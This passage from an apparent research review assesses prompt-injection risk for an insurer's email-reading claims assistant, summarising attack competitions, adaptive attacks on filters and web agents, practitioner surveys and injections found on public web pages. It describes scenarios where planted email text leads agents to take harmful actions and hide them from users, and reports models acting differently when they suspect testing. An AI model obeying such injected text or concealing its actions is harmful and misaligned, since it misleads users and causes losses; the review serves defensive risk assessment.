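A fixed test set overstates the robustness of any filter the insurer might buy. Suppose a vendor reports that its filter stops 990 of 1,000 known malicious emails. If those emails are public, the vendor may have trained the filter on them or similar ones. Even if it did not, it may have tried several versions and sold the one that scored best. This would be a modest problem in most uses of machine learning, because new cases resemble old ones. A fraudster, however, rewrites each rejected email until one gets through, so the emails that matter are missing from the test. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public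 benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary workplace procedure, and a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging many legitimate messages.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, but did not measure how much effort that took. They deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power and, against the filters, access to the detector's confidence score. Their tests also differ between defences, so the table is not a guide to choosing between them. None of the twelve defences works like CaMeL, which relies on ordinary software outside the model to control the model's actions.

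### Two public competitions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which a mixed group of people attacked the models themselves. The security company Gray Swan hosted it, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. They made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

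Each scenario had an ordinary task, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker had to make the agent take. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controlled the text of a marketing email and had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Other scenarios involved agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen.

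In nearly all the scenarios, the attacker also had to hide the attack. Users tend to read an agent's final reply and not the long log of its actions, so they can miss an attack if the reply shows no sign of it. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the reply showed any sign of the attack.

Every model failed some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% of about 19,600. These rates cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers excluded four from an opening round. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had proposed the competition, but contestants saw only randomly assigned names for the models. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a hard science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded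 only 4.8% of the time. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability.

The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the remaining conditions in roughly half of those. The most robust models, including Claude Opus 4.5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. The insurer should plan with the rates of harmful action, because a wrongful payment of £400 has still been made even if the assistant admits to it. An admission might give staff a chance to recall the money.

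In other ways the competition was easier for attackers than real life. Contestants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. A fraudster who emails the claims assistant sees none of its instructions and has to guess what its tools are called. The organisers also had vendors switch off any extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn that their rates are an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, and do not measure how often real attacks succeed.

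Calling these rates an upper bound is slightly too strong, because they average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An insurer targeted by one of those experts could do worse than the average, even if the expert knows less about the system. Contestants also had only a single turn, whereas a real attacker can sometimes build up an attack over several messages.

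Gray Swan had hosted a larger competition in March and April 2025, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The similarity to the later competition's 3.2% means little, because many contestants in the earlier one attacked as the agent's own user, and none had to conceal their attacks.

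Zou and colleagues also report success rates per user session, which were 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones. Counting by session is presumably why their overall average, 12.7%, is so much higher than 3.4%. The claims assistant faces indirect injection with every email. The difference between 27.1% and the 3.2% from 2026 does not show that agents became eight times safer.

A fairer comparison is the number of scenarios in which no attack on a model succeeded. In 2025, contestants broke every model in every type of scenario they tried. In the later competition, they broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. That looks like progress by at least one developer, although each model faced far fewer attempts in the later competition, and the concealment rule made it harder for an attack to succeed.

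### Newer models

The models in both competitions are now old, and their best successors do much better. The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July 2026 results from Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark. The results give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in fifteen attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
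|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the same benchmark. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model.)

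The rate for a single model can vary widely with the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests. With the 20.0% above, three rates were available for GPT-5.6 Sol that summer, the highest about 400 times the lowest. The tests differed in the type of attack, the attacker and the number of attempts allowed. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a product.

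The agent's environment matters about as much. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a graphical interface. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 working as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's report on that model. On coding tasks, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against the later Claude Fable 5. The insurer therefore needs a figure for an agent that reads emails and makes payments, because a coding result for the same model is a poor substitute.

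The safeguards on Opus 4.8 cut the rate about sixtyfold. The filters that Nasr and colleagues broke more than 90% of the time faced attackers who could read the filter's confidence score after each attempt and had plenty of computing power to exploit it. A filter can fail against attackers with those advantages and still stop nearly everyone else.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This result is impressive, but it doesn't rule out a low rate of successful attacks. If 2.3% of all browser scenarios were breakable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no breakable ones about one time in twenty. The designers also chose the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and a real attacker looks for situations nobody thought of.

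A good score is also harder to interpret when developers have already seen similar attacks, for the same reason as the filter vendor's 990 out of 1,000. Zou and colleagues turned the best attacks of 2025 into a benchmark, and ten tries from it were enough to break most models of the time in nearly every scenario. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% on this benchmark for one attempt and close to zero even for a hundred. Much of the improvement is probably real. But after the 2026 competition, the organisers helped developers repair weaknesses by giving them the successful attacks on their own models.

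The models may also recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models voiced, more often than any other recent Claude model, a suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, failure rates measured in the laboratory will be lower than those in real use.

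### Pop-ups that fool web agents

Researchers have also tested adaptive attacks on agents that look at web pages. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. A pop-up might ask the agent to sign in again or prove that it was human, but its button led to the attacker's page or a malicious download. The screen did not show the button's address. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the final step, such as typing a password into the attacker's form.

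The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise the pop-up over up to ten rounds. These attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, averaged over all the defences. But the agents in the main experiment ran on a small open model, and the original pop-ups succeeded against them 89% to 92% of the time with no defence. Most of the defences had hardly any effect even before the attacker adapted, so there was little for the attacker to overcome.

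The evidence about adaptation comes from the few defences that worked at first. SnapGuard, which checks screenshots for signs of an attack, held the attack success rate against one type of agent to 15.9% when the pop-ups did not change, but the rate rose to 80.6% after the attacker adapted. With a defence that shows the agent worked examples of caution, the rate against another type of agent rose from 36.9% to 69.8%.

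Zhang and colleagues then retrained a detector on their own attack pages, and it stopped every attack. But it also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1% before retraining. That is too many false alarms for a claims department to work with. The perfect score was also for the original pop-ups, before any attacker had adapted to the retrained detector. Most of the twelve defences had the same kind of result before Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

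### How attempts add up

The earlier calculation for a filter that lets 5% of malicious emails through works for any success rate p. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to one half gives the number of attempts that an attacker needs for an even chance:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p).

At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, an attacker needs 8 attempts for a 50% chance of success and 26 for a 90% chance. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, the attacker needs 139 and 460. By this calculation, the more robust model would delay a successful attack on the insurer, but not by much if the attacker uses a program to send the emails.

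Real attempts are not independent, however. Some tests report success after one attempt and after many, so we can check the formula against them. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from another Gray Swan test, which used attacks that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls "very strong".

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
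|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, and the gap is widest after many attempts. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all systems are immune to an attacker's methods and each attempt on the other half has a 1% chance of success. The average success rate is 0.5%, so the formula predicts a 50% chance of success after 139 attempts. By then the attacker will have broken about 38% of the systems, and can never break more than half.

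The 2026 competition shows the same pattern. Contestants made an average of about 324 attempts per scenario against Claude Opus 4.5. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have had no successes in about 7 of the 37 scenarios, but they had none in 24. Contestants did not spread their effort evenly, which accounts for some of the difference, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

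This matters to the insurer because it has only one claims assistant. A published average of 0.5% is consistent with a particular attacker never succeeding against that assistant, or succeeding once in every twenty attempts. The insurer would learn more from attacking its own system than from a more precise published average.

Other kinds of dependence help the attacker, who can resend a text that has already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT models. The chance of success can therefore rise from under 1% to over 50% once an attacker has found a text that works.

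The same wording can also work in other scenarios and against other models. One contestant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 scenarios and against 9 models. A sample of 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, but attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A fraudster may therefore have made hundreds of attempts on another company's assistant before first emailing the insurer.

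### What a breakable defence is worth

One successful attack refutes the claim that a defence always works, but a series of failed attacks cannot prove it, since a better attacker may come along. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise states that seeing no failures in the company's tests of the model's alignment does not establish reliability across settings. The insurer also cannot use these experiments to predict how many attacks to expect next year. That depends on how many people try, what they know and whether they can make money from it. The experimenters set all three when they recruited the attackers and paid them prizes.

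Defenders can reply that few security measures come with a guarantee, and that a defence skilled attackers can break can still stop less skilled ones. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers, as one component of a broader defence. But they would not call a defence secure if anyone could overcome it by renting a cluster of processors for a day.

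The earlier fraud example helps show when the reply works. Each malicious email costs £5 and a success pays £400, so an email is worth sending only if it succeeds more than 1.25% of the time. At a success rate of 8.5%, the average email brings in £34. At 0.5% it brings in £2, and a fraudster who knows this will not send it. In that case a better model has prevented the fraud, even though anyone with enough patience could still break it.

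A more ambitious fraudster might accept the early losses. At a 0.5% success rate, the first success takes 200 emails on average, which cost £1,000, and pays £400. But if the successful text then works half the time, each further email earns an average of £195 after costs, and the fraudster should be in profit after four more. The low success rate only delays the insurer's loss unless the insurer freezes the account long before the 200th email, or notices the first wrongful payment and blocks whatever caused it.

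## What practitioners report in surveys and interviews

The researchers who ran those experiments decided how much access the attackers had. The insurer needs to know how much access outsiders have to systems like its own, and how often anyone has misused it. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have asked people who build machine learning systems both questions. These practitioners know a good deal about access, because they set it up, but much less about attacks. Most of the surveys predate language models that read email and make payments.

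### The picture from 2020 to 2023

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who was more worried about phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools.

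Kumar and colleagues also asked which single attack would do the most damage. Ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and two chose evasion, the attack researchers had studied most. The interviewers suspected that poisoning stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. No organisation chose a supply-chain attack, although 26 of the 28 built their models with somebody else's toolkit or service. Each organisation could pick only one attack, so some may have worried about suppliers too. But many security analysts wrongly assumed that the popular toolkits had already been tested against attacks on models.

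Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 83 practitioners online in the second half of 2020. The survey described four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and 24% of participants had heard of none of them. About 65% considered it important or very important to secure their models, but the importance they gave to security had almost no correlation (0.07) with how much they knew about attacks and defences. Participants with more experience in machine learning tended to know more (a correlation of 0.36), while academic degrees made no clear difference. Some participants from companies of all sizes said that nobody was responsible for securing the models. One participant, who relied on cloud services to train models and store data, hoped that the default security was enough.

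Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why practitioners rarely defend their models against attacks. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning. Only one had implemented a defence, and none monitored a model for attacks. Clients and managers decided what a project required, and they had rarely heard of the attacks either. Research papers were hard to follow and seldom came with production-ready software. Only one participant, who worked in the defence sector, could recall a task that explicitly considered such attacks.

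Compliance did little to teach participants about attacks on models. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing, and no participant had learned about these attacks from them. One participant had taken certifications "to convince the big clients that you are really data privacy oriented". Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate for practitioners that covered attacks on models, so a client could not have asked for one. ISO/IEC 42001 came out a few months later, but it does not certify what individual engineers know.

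These studies can make companies look more negligent than they were. Mink and colleagues asked about defences specific to machine learning. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, up to half of the participants had implemented more conventional measures, such as access control and records of where data came from. Many of the specialist defences have since failed against adaptive attacks, so a company that ignored them in 2020 and only restricted access to its model may well have chosen correctly. The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse, because it left companies unable to tell whether they had chosen correctly.

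### How many had seen an attack

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes. When the researchers asked for a description, only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on the machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, and four described conventional attacks, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave too little detail to classify.

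Even these five are not all clear cases. Two respondents reported image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. A third reported job seekers who spammed a system to find out what worked. A fourth wrote vaguely about somebody retraining systems to give false outputs. The fifth gave the most detailed report, which described poisoning by insiders. Employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. An insurer gives its claims handlers the same motive and access when it asks them to mark past claims as honest or fraudulent so that a model can take over some of their work.

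The insurer cannot use 17.3% or 3.6% as n₀, the number of successful attacks it should expect in a year without a defence. The question did not ask about a fixed period, and a participant who had worked on ten systems counted the same as someone who had worked on a single system.

The participants also explained why they considered particular attacks relevant or irrelevant. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the training data (14 replies). Nine people said poisoning did not apply to their use of machine learning, and eight doubted that an attacker would bother. The replies on evasion were similar. Thirteen people dismissed model stealing because of how they used their models, and three did so because they replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless.

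Most of these replies are reasonable arguments about a threat model. A company that trains only on its own clinical studies is less exposed to poisoning than one that trains on text from the web. But some replies rested on a misunderstanding. Five people who dismissed evasion cited their training data, for instance its high quality, but good training data does not stop an attacker from altering an input later.

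This survey supports two of the conclusions from 2020. Poisoning was again the most feared attack, and conventional security was still the larger concern. Grosse and colleagues asked an open question about security challenges before naming any attacks, and counted 35 mentions of conventional security problems and 21 of attacks on machine learning. They could not confirm that practitioners still found such attacks futuristic. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) repeats that researchers mostly study evasion while practitioners worry about poisoning and theft, but it draws this from earlier work and so adds no new evidence.

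People who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them and had more safeguards, but did not report significantly more attacks. Knowing about attacks may make people worry, or worried people may read more about them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* that concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. However, they surveyed only twelve people, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. They tested six such relationships, and neither of the two results for security would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for running that many tests.

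### What outsiders could reach in 2023

Practitioners' fear of attacks is a poor measure of how exposed their systems are, so Grosse and colleagues asked about access in their next survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between 21 April and 6 July 2023, 271 practitioners answered some or all of 43 questions about a system they worked on. About half had models in production. The researchers then compared the answers with the access that published attacks require.

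Two arrangements were much more common than any other. In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could send inputs to the model and see its outputs. In 25.1%, they had no access to the inputs, outputs, training data or model. In another 7.4%, they could send inputs but not see the outputs.

White-box evasion was possible for 4.1% of the sample and black-box evasion for 34.6%. Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, and the data was public in only 6.6%.

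Most published attacks fit these conditions poorly. Grosse and colleagues used published research reviews to find how much training data each attack alters or how many queries it needs. To estimate how much training data an outsider might alter, they asked practitioners what share of it came from public sources.

| Attack | What most of the reviewed papers assume | How common this was in the sample |
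|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) | At most 10.7% took this share of their data from public sources |
| Backdoor | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (20 of 32 papers) | As for poisoning |
| Black-box evasion | 100 to 1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 4.8% had a query limit in this range |
| Model stealing | 100 to 100,000 queries (25 of 40 papers) | 12.2% had a query limit in this range |

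Practice was closer to all or nothing. Of the participants, 30.3% used no public training data, 20.4% used less than 10%, and up to 30.3% used more than 30%. Similarly, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than a hundred, and about 16% set no limit.

Suppose the insurer retrains its fraud model on a year's 20,000 claims. An attacker would have to file 2,000 to 6,000 of them to control the 10% to 30% in the poisoning assumption. A gang that files 20 claims controls 0.1%, so an experiment in which the attacker alters 20% of the data provides little evidence of what this gang could do.

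### Too generous, but not irrelevant

Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often "too generous with the attacker". Each of the six attacks they examined was still possible against some systems in the sample, so their data would not support ignoring the attacks, nor did they suggest that companies could.

One reason is that an attack's query requirement is a minimum, so an evasion attack that needs 500 queries is possible wherever the limit is higher. About 24% of the sample allowed more than 1,000 queries or set no limit. The 4.8% in the table covers only systems with a limit in the range that researchers usually study, so it understates how many systems such an attack could reach. A limit may also be raised later, for example for a large customer. Grosse and colleagues advise against relying on query limits in a security assessment.

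The same reasoning applies to poisoning, but less strongly. A company that takes half of its training data from the web is in principle open to an attack that requires poisoning 20% of the data. But a single attacker would have to control a large part of what the company collects, so the public share is only an upper limit on how much an attacker could poison. The few attacks that succeed with less than 3% of the data are more worrying.

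Attackers can also get round a company's access controls by tampering with public data or third-party models before the company uses them. Among participants whose final training data was inaccessible, only 47.1% used no public data, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Of the whole sample, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, meaning that they trained them further on their own data. If an attacker has already put a backdoor in the original model, restricting access to the company's data doesn't prevent the attack. Only 12 of the 32 backdoor papers studied this situation, so researchers may have paid too little attention to a common weakness.

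Grosse and colleagues recommend more work on attacks that need fewer than a hundred queries, need less than a tenth of the training data, or work without access to the model's outputs. This fits the case studies in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, where attackers mostly used simpler methods. For the insurer, this means checking what access a published attack needs before considering its success rate.

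They also found no significant relationship between participants' knowledge of AI security and the access their systems allowed. They infer that security is not the main influence on access and that regulation is needed. The inference is weak, partly because their test was strict (56 comparisons, each requiring p < 0.0009) and partly because what a company sells often determines the access it has to allow. A translation company has to let strangers send it text, even if its engineers know a lot about evasion attacks.

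### Systems that read strangers' messages and act on them

Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. That was sensible for a study of trained classifiers, but the survey therefore leaves out systems like the claims assistant, where the answers to the questions about access are different.

In 2023, 48.1% of participants said that outsiders could not query their model. Every email a customer sends to the insurer goes into its assistant's model, but the insurer might give the same answer because the assistant works in the background and customers have no login or chat window. An attacker can tell from the payment whether the attack worked, without seeing the model's output. The attacker also needs no training data, and a single email may be enough if its text has already worked against another company that rents the same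 model.

The two most common general reasons for dismissing attacks in the 2022 survey were that outsiders cannot reach the data and that nobody would bother. Neither reason still holds for a company whose model reads strangers' emails and can send money. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications because attackers can use it to misuse whatever tools the model is connected to. Prompt injection was not among the eleven attacks that Kumar and colleagues presented to their interviewees in 2020. The OWASP ranking is a judgement about risk and not a count of attacks, but it shows how much concern about prompt injection has grown since then.

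In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed recent evidence on how companies build agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot. Teams dealt with security mainly by restricting what the agent could do. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Several teams released an agent to their own staff first, where mistakes would do less harm and people could watch it more closely. Even when agents served customers, a human expert usually made the final check.

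These builders relied on limits outside the model rather than on its ability to recognise an attack. This is encouraging because it resembles what the arguments from design recommend. But they may not have chosen the right limits. The claims assistant can lose money in three steps, by reading an email, looking up a policy and making a payment, so a person who steps in after the tenth step is too late. Employees were the main users of 52% of the agents, but an agent that only claims handlers can use is still exposed if they ask it to read customers' emails.

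Three quarters of the teams did no formal benchmarking and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions in live use. A team with no benchmark for ordinary work is unlikely to have one for attacks, so it probably does not know its attack success rate. Some teams also kept old models running because a new one would break the prompts and software built around its predecessor. The newest models resist injection much better than those of 2025, but companies still using older models do not get that benefit.

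Pan and colleagues found that reliability was the top development challenge, ahead of security. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of research on agents, calls security a primary barrier to deploying them. Both may be right, because Pan and colleagues' main analysis covers only systems that reached at least a pilot. It leaves out companies that abandoned an agent before that stage because they could not make it secure.

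### What people do not notice or will not say

The way researchers recruit people affects what they find. Boenisch and colleagues told visitors that their survey was about security and privacy awareness. Of the 1,471 people who followed the link, 94 finished, and the 83 in the analysis were probably more interested in the subject than most. Mink and colleagues avoided this by advertising paid interviews on Upwork, a site for freelancers, without mentioning security. Nearly half of their participants did not know about attacks on machine learning, while 24% of those in the earlier survey had heard of none of the four attacks. The questions differed, and freelancers on Upwork are not typical either, but self-selection would produce a difference in this direction.

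Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for their 2023 survey. That margin assumes a random sample, but they found participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities. Missing answers matter more, because 68 of the 271 participants left at least one of the main access questions blank. The true share of the sample whose systems let outsiders send inputs and see outputs could be anywhere from the published 32.8%, if none of those 68 had such a system, to 57.9%, if all of them did. People may have skipped the questions because they did not know the answer or found it embarrassing.

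Multiple-choice answers about threats can also suggest more understanding than respondents have. In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it.

The number of reported attacks is the least reliable result. Suppose that a is the share of practitioners whose systems someone has attacked, d is the chance that they noticed, and w is the chance that they would admit it. If f is the share who mistake something else for an attack, the share who report one is roughly

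r = a × d × w + f.

In the 2022 survey, 3.6% of respondents reported an attack. If the two doubtful reports about self-driving vehicles were mistakes, the figure falls to 2.2%. In that case, if practitioners noticed half of all attacks and admitted half of those, about 8.6% had been attacked. If they noticed one in ten and still admitted half of those, about 43% had. Nobody knows what share of attacks practitioners notice or what share of those they admit, so the survey is compatible with attacks being rare or common.

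There is reason to think that practitioners were unlikely to notice an attack. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers were spread so evenly around 50 that the researchers discarded them as uninformative.

Reluctance to discuss security is harder to measure. Anonymous questionnaires probably help, but interviewees have to trust the interviewer. Kumar and colleagues all worked for Microsoft, which sells machine learning services, and three government organisations in their study did not give a satisfactory answer about whether they secured their systems. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes the same difficulty in interviews with 22 practitioners of red teaming, which means attacking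 a system on purpose to find its faults. Companies keep much of this work confidential, and people tend to remember their own work as tidier than it was. The researchers therefore read each participant's published papers and datasets beforehand and based their questions on them.

Even studies of red teaming may not cover the kind of security an insurer needs. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports 17 interviews in China and focuses on harm to users from a model's output. Its researchers excluded two people who tested AI systems in textile factories, because the risk there was defective cloth. They might also have excluded someone who tested whether a claims assistant could be tricked into overpaying, because the victim would be the insurer.

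Watching people work avoids some of these problems. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed software developers about security, then observed them completing a task with an AI coding assistant to compare what they said with what they did. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on 25 interviews with staff who look for intrusions.

The insurer can do something similar with its own engineers. If they say that no outsider can reach the model, the insurer can email the claims address from a private account and check the logs to see whether the model read the message.

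## Attacks observed on systems in use

Surveys cover only the attacks that practitioners notice and are willing to mention. Researchers can avoid both problems by looking for attacks themselves in the records of live systems, on public web pages, or among computers that respond to an internet scan, though their findings depend heavily on where they look.

### Phishing pages that puzzled a live detector

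Most research on evasion has assumed an attacker who computes gradients to find the most damaging change to an input. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, asked whether any criminal had done this. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no such case. A security company then gave them data from its working phishing detector, which used deep learning to recognise web pages that imitate a company's site to steal passwords.

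In July 2022, the detector could not classify some 9,000 phishing pages with confidence, and experts had to sort them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found decades-old tricks that require no knowledge of the model, such as stretching a company's logo or writing its name in a different style.

The researchers found no sign that attackers used gradients, but say they cannot prove that attackers never do. Their sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would omit any page that the detector confidently passed as legitimate, however that page was designed. An insurer studying its fraud model this way should have investigators read a random sample of the claims the model passed with confidence, as well as those it scored with low confidence.

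Another case study, of spam detection at Facebook, helps explain why attackers might not use gradients. A spammer had to get past four layers of detection. The first layers blocked bulk activity, including the repeated test messages that many published attacks require, and few events reached the deep learning in the last layer. The system also responded after a delay, so spammers got little feedback to learn from.

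The other case was a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. Researchers usually judge an attack by the number of queries it needs, but a criminal in a hurry might reasonably prefer the third-place team's method.

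Later work on a much larger sample also found simple tricks. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. They report that performance was 20.7% lower than on curated datasets. The failures included pages with no logo, which gave logo-matching detectors nothing to match, and a Facebook imitation with the name in capitals. But Ji and colleagues ran these detectors themselves after collecting the pages, so a missing logo may have been carelessness rather than attempted evasion.

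*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim and does not add an independent search.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Prompt injection needs no gradients either, since anyone who can write a sentence can attempt it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections across 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Further examples from two services that scan internet-connected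 machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites).

| Main purposes | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce rubbish | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a harmful command, such as deleting a database | 157 | 24 |
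| Obtain secrets or the system's hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |

Some injections have several purposes, so the rows overlap. The last two malicious purposes, harmful commands and theft of information, account for at most 170 injections, or 1.1% of the total.

Khodayari and colleagues seem too harsh in classing the injections that produce rubbish as offensive. The most common template is a request for random numbers, and website operators placed 78% of all the injections. Many of these operators probably just want to spoil the data of companies that copy their pages.

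Google, in *AI threats in the wild* (2026), describes much the same mixture. Its researchers scanned several editions of Common Crawl for suspicious phrases, used the company's Gemini model to classify the matches, and had people review the results. They found:

- pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone;
- guidance from website owners on how to summarise their pages;
- attempts to make assistants recommend a business;
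- deterrents, including a link to a page that never finishes loading;
- a small number of attempts to steal data, one of them evidently a website author's experiment;
- commands to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work.

Google saw a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026 but does not give the number of cases. The rise could easily be chance if cases went from 25 to 33, but not if they went from 2,500 to 3,300.

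Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a more malicious mix of injections in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). Of these, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, and 6.2% to make an agent spend money. The data come from the company's own monitoring, which may well pick up more malicious sites than a general archive. Unit 42 does not say how many injections it found, so the 14.2% could be ten cases or a thousand.

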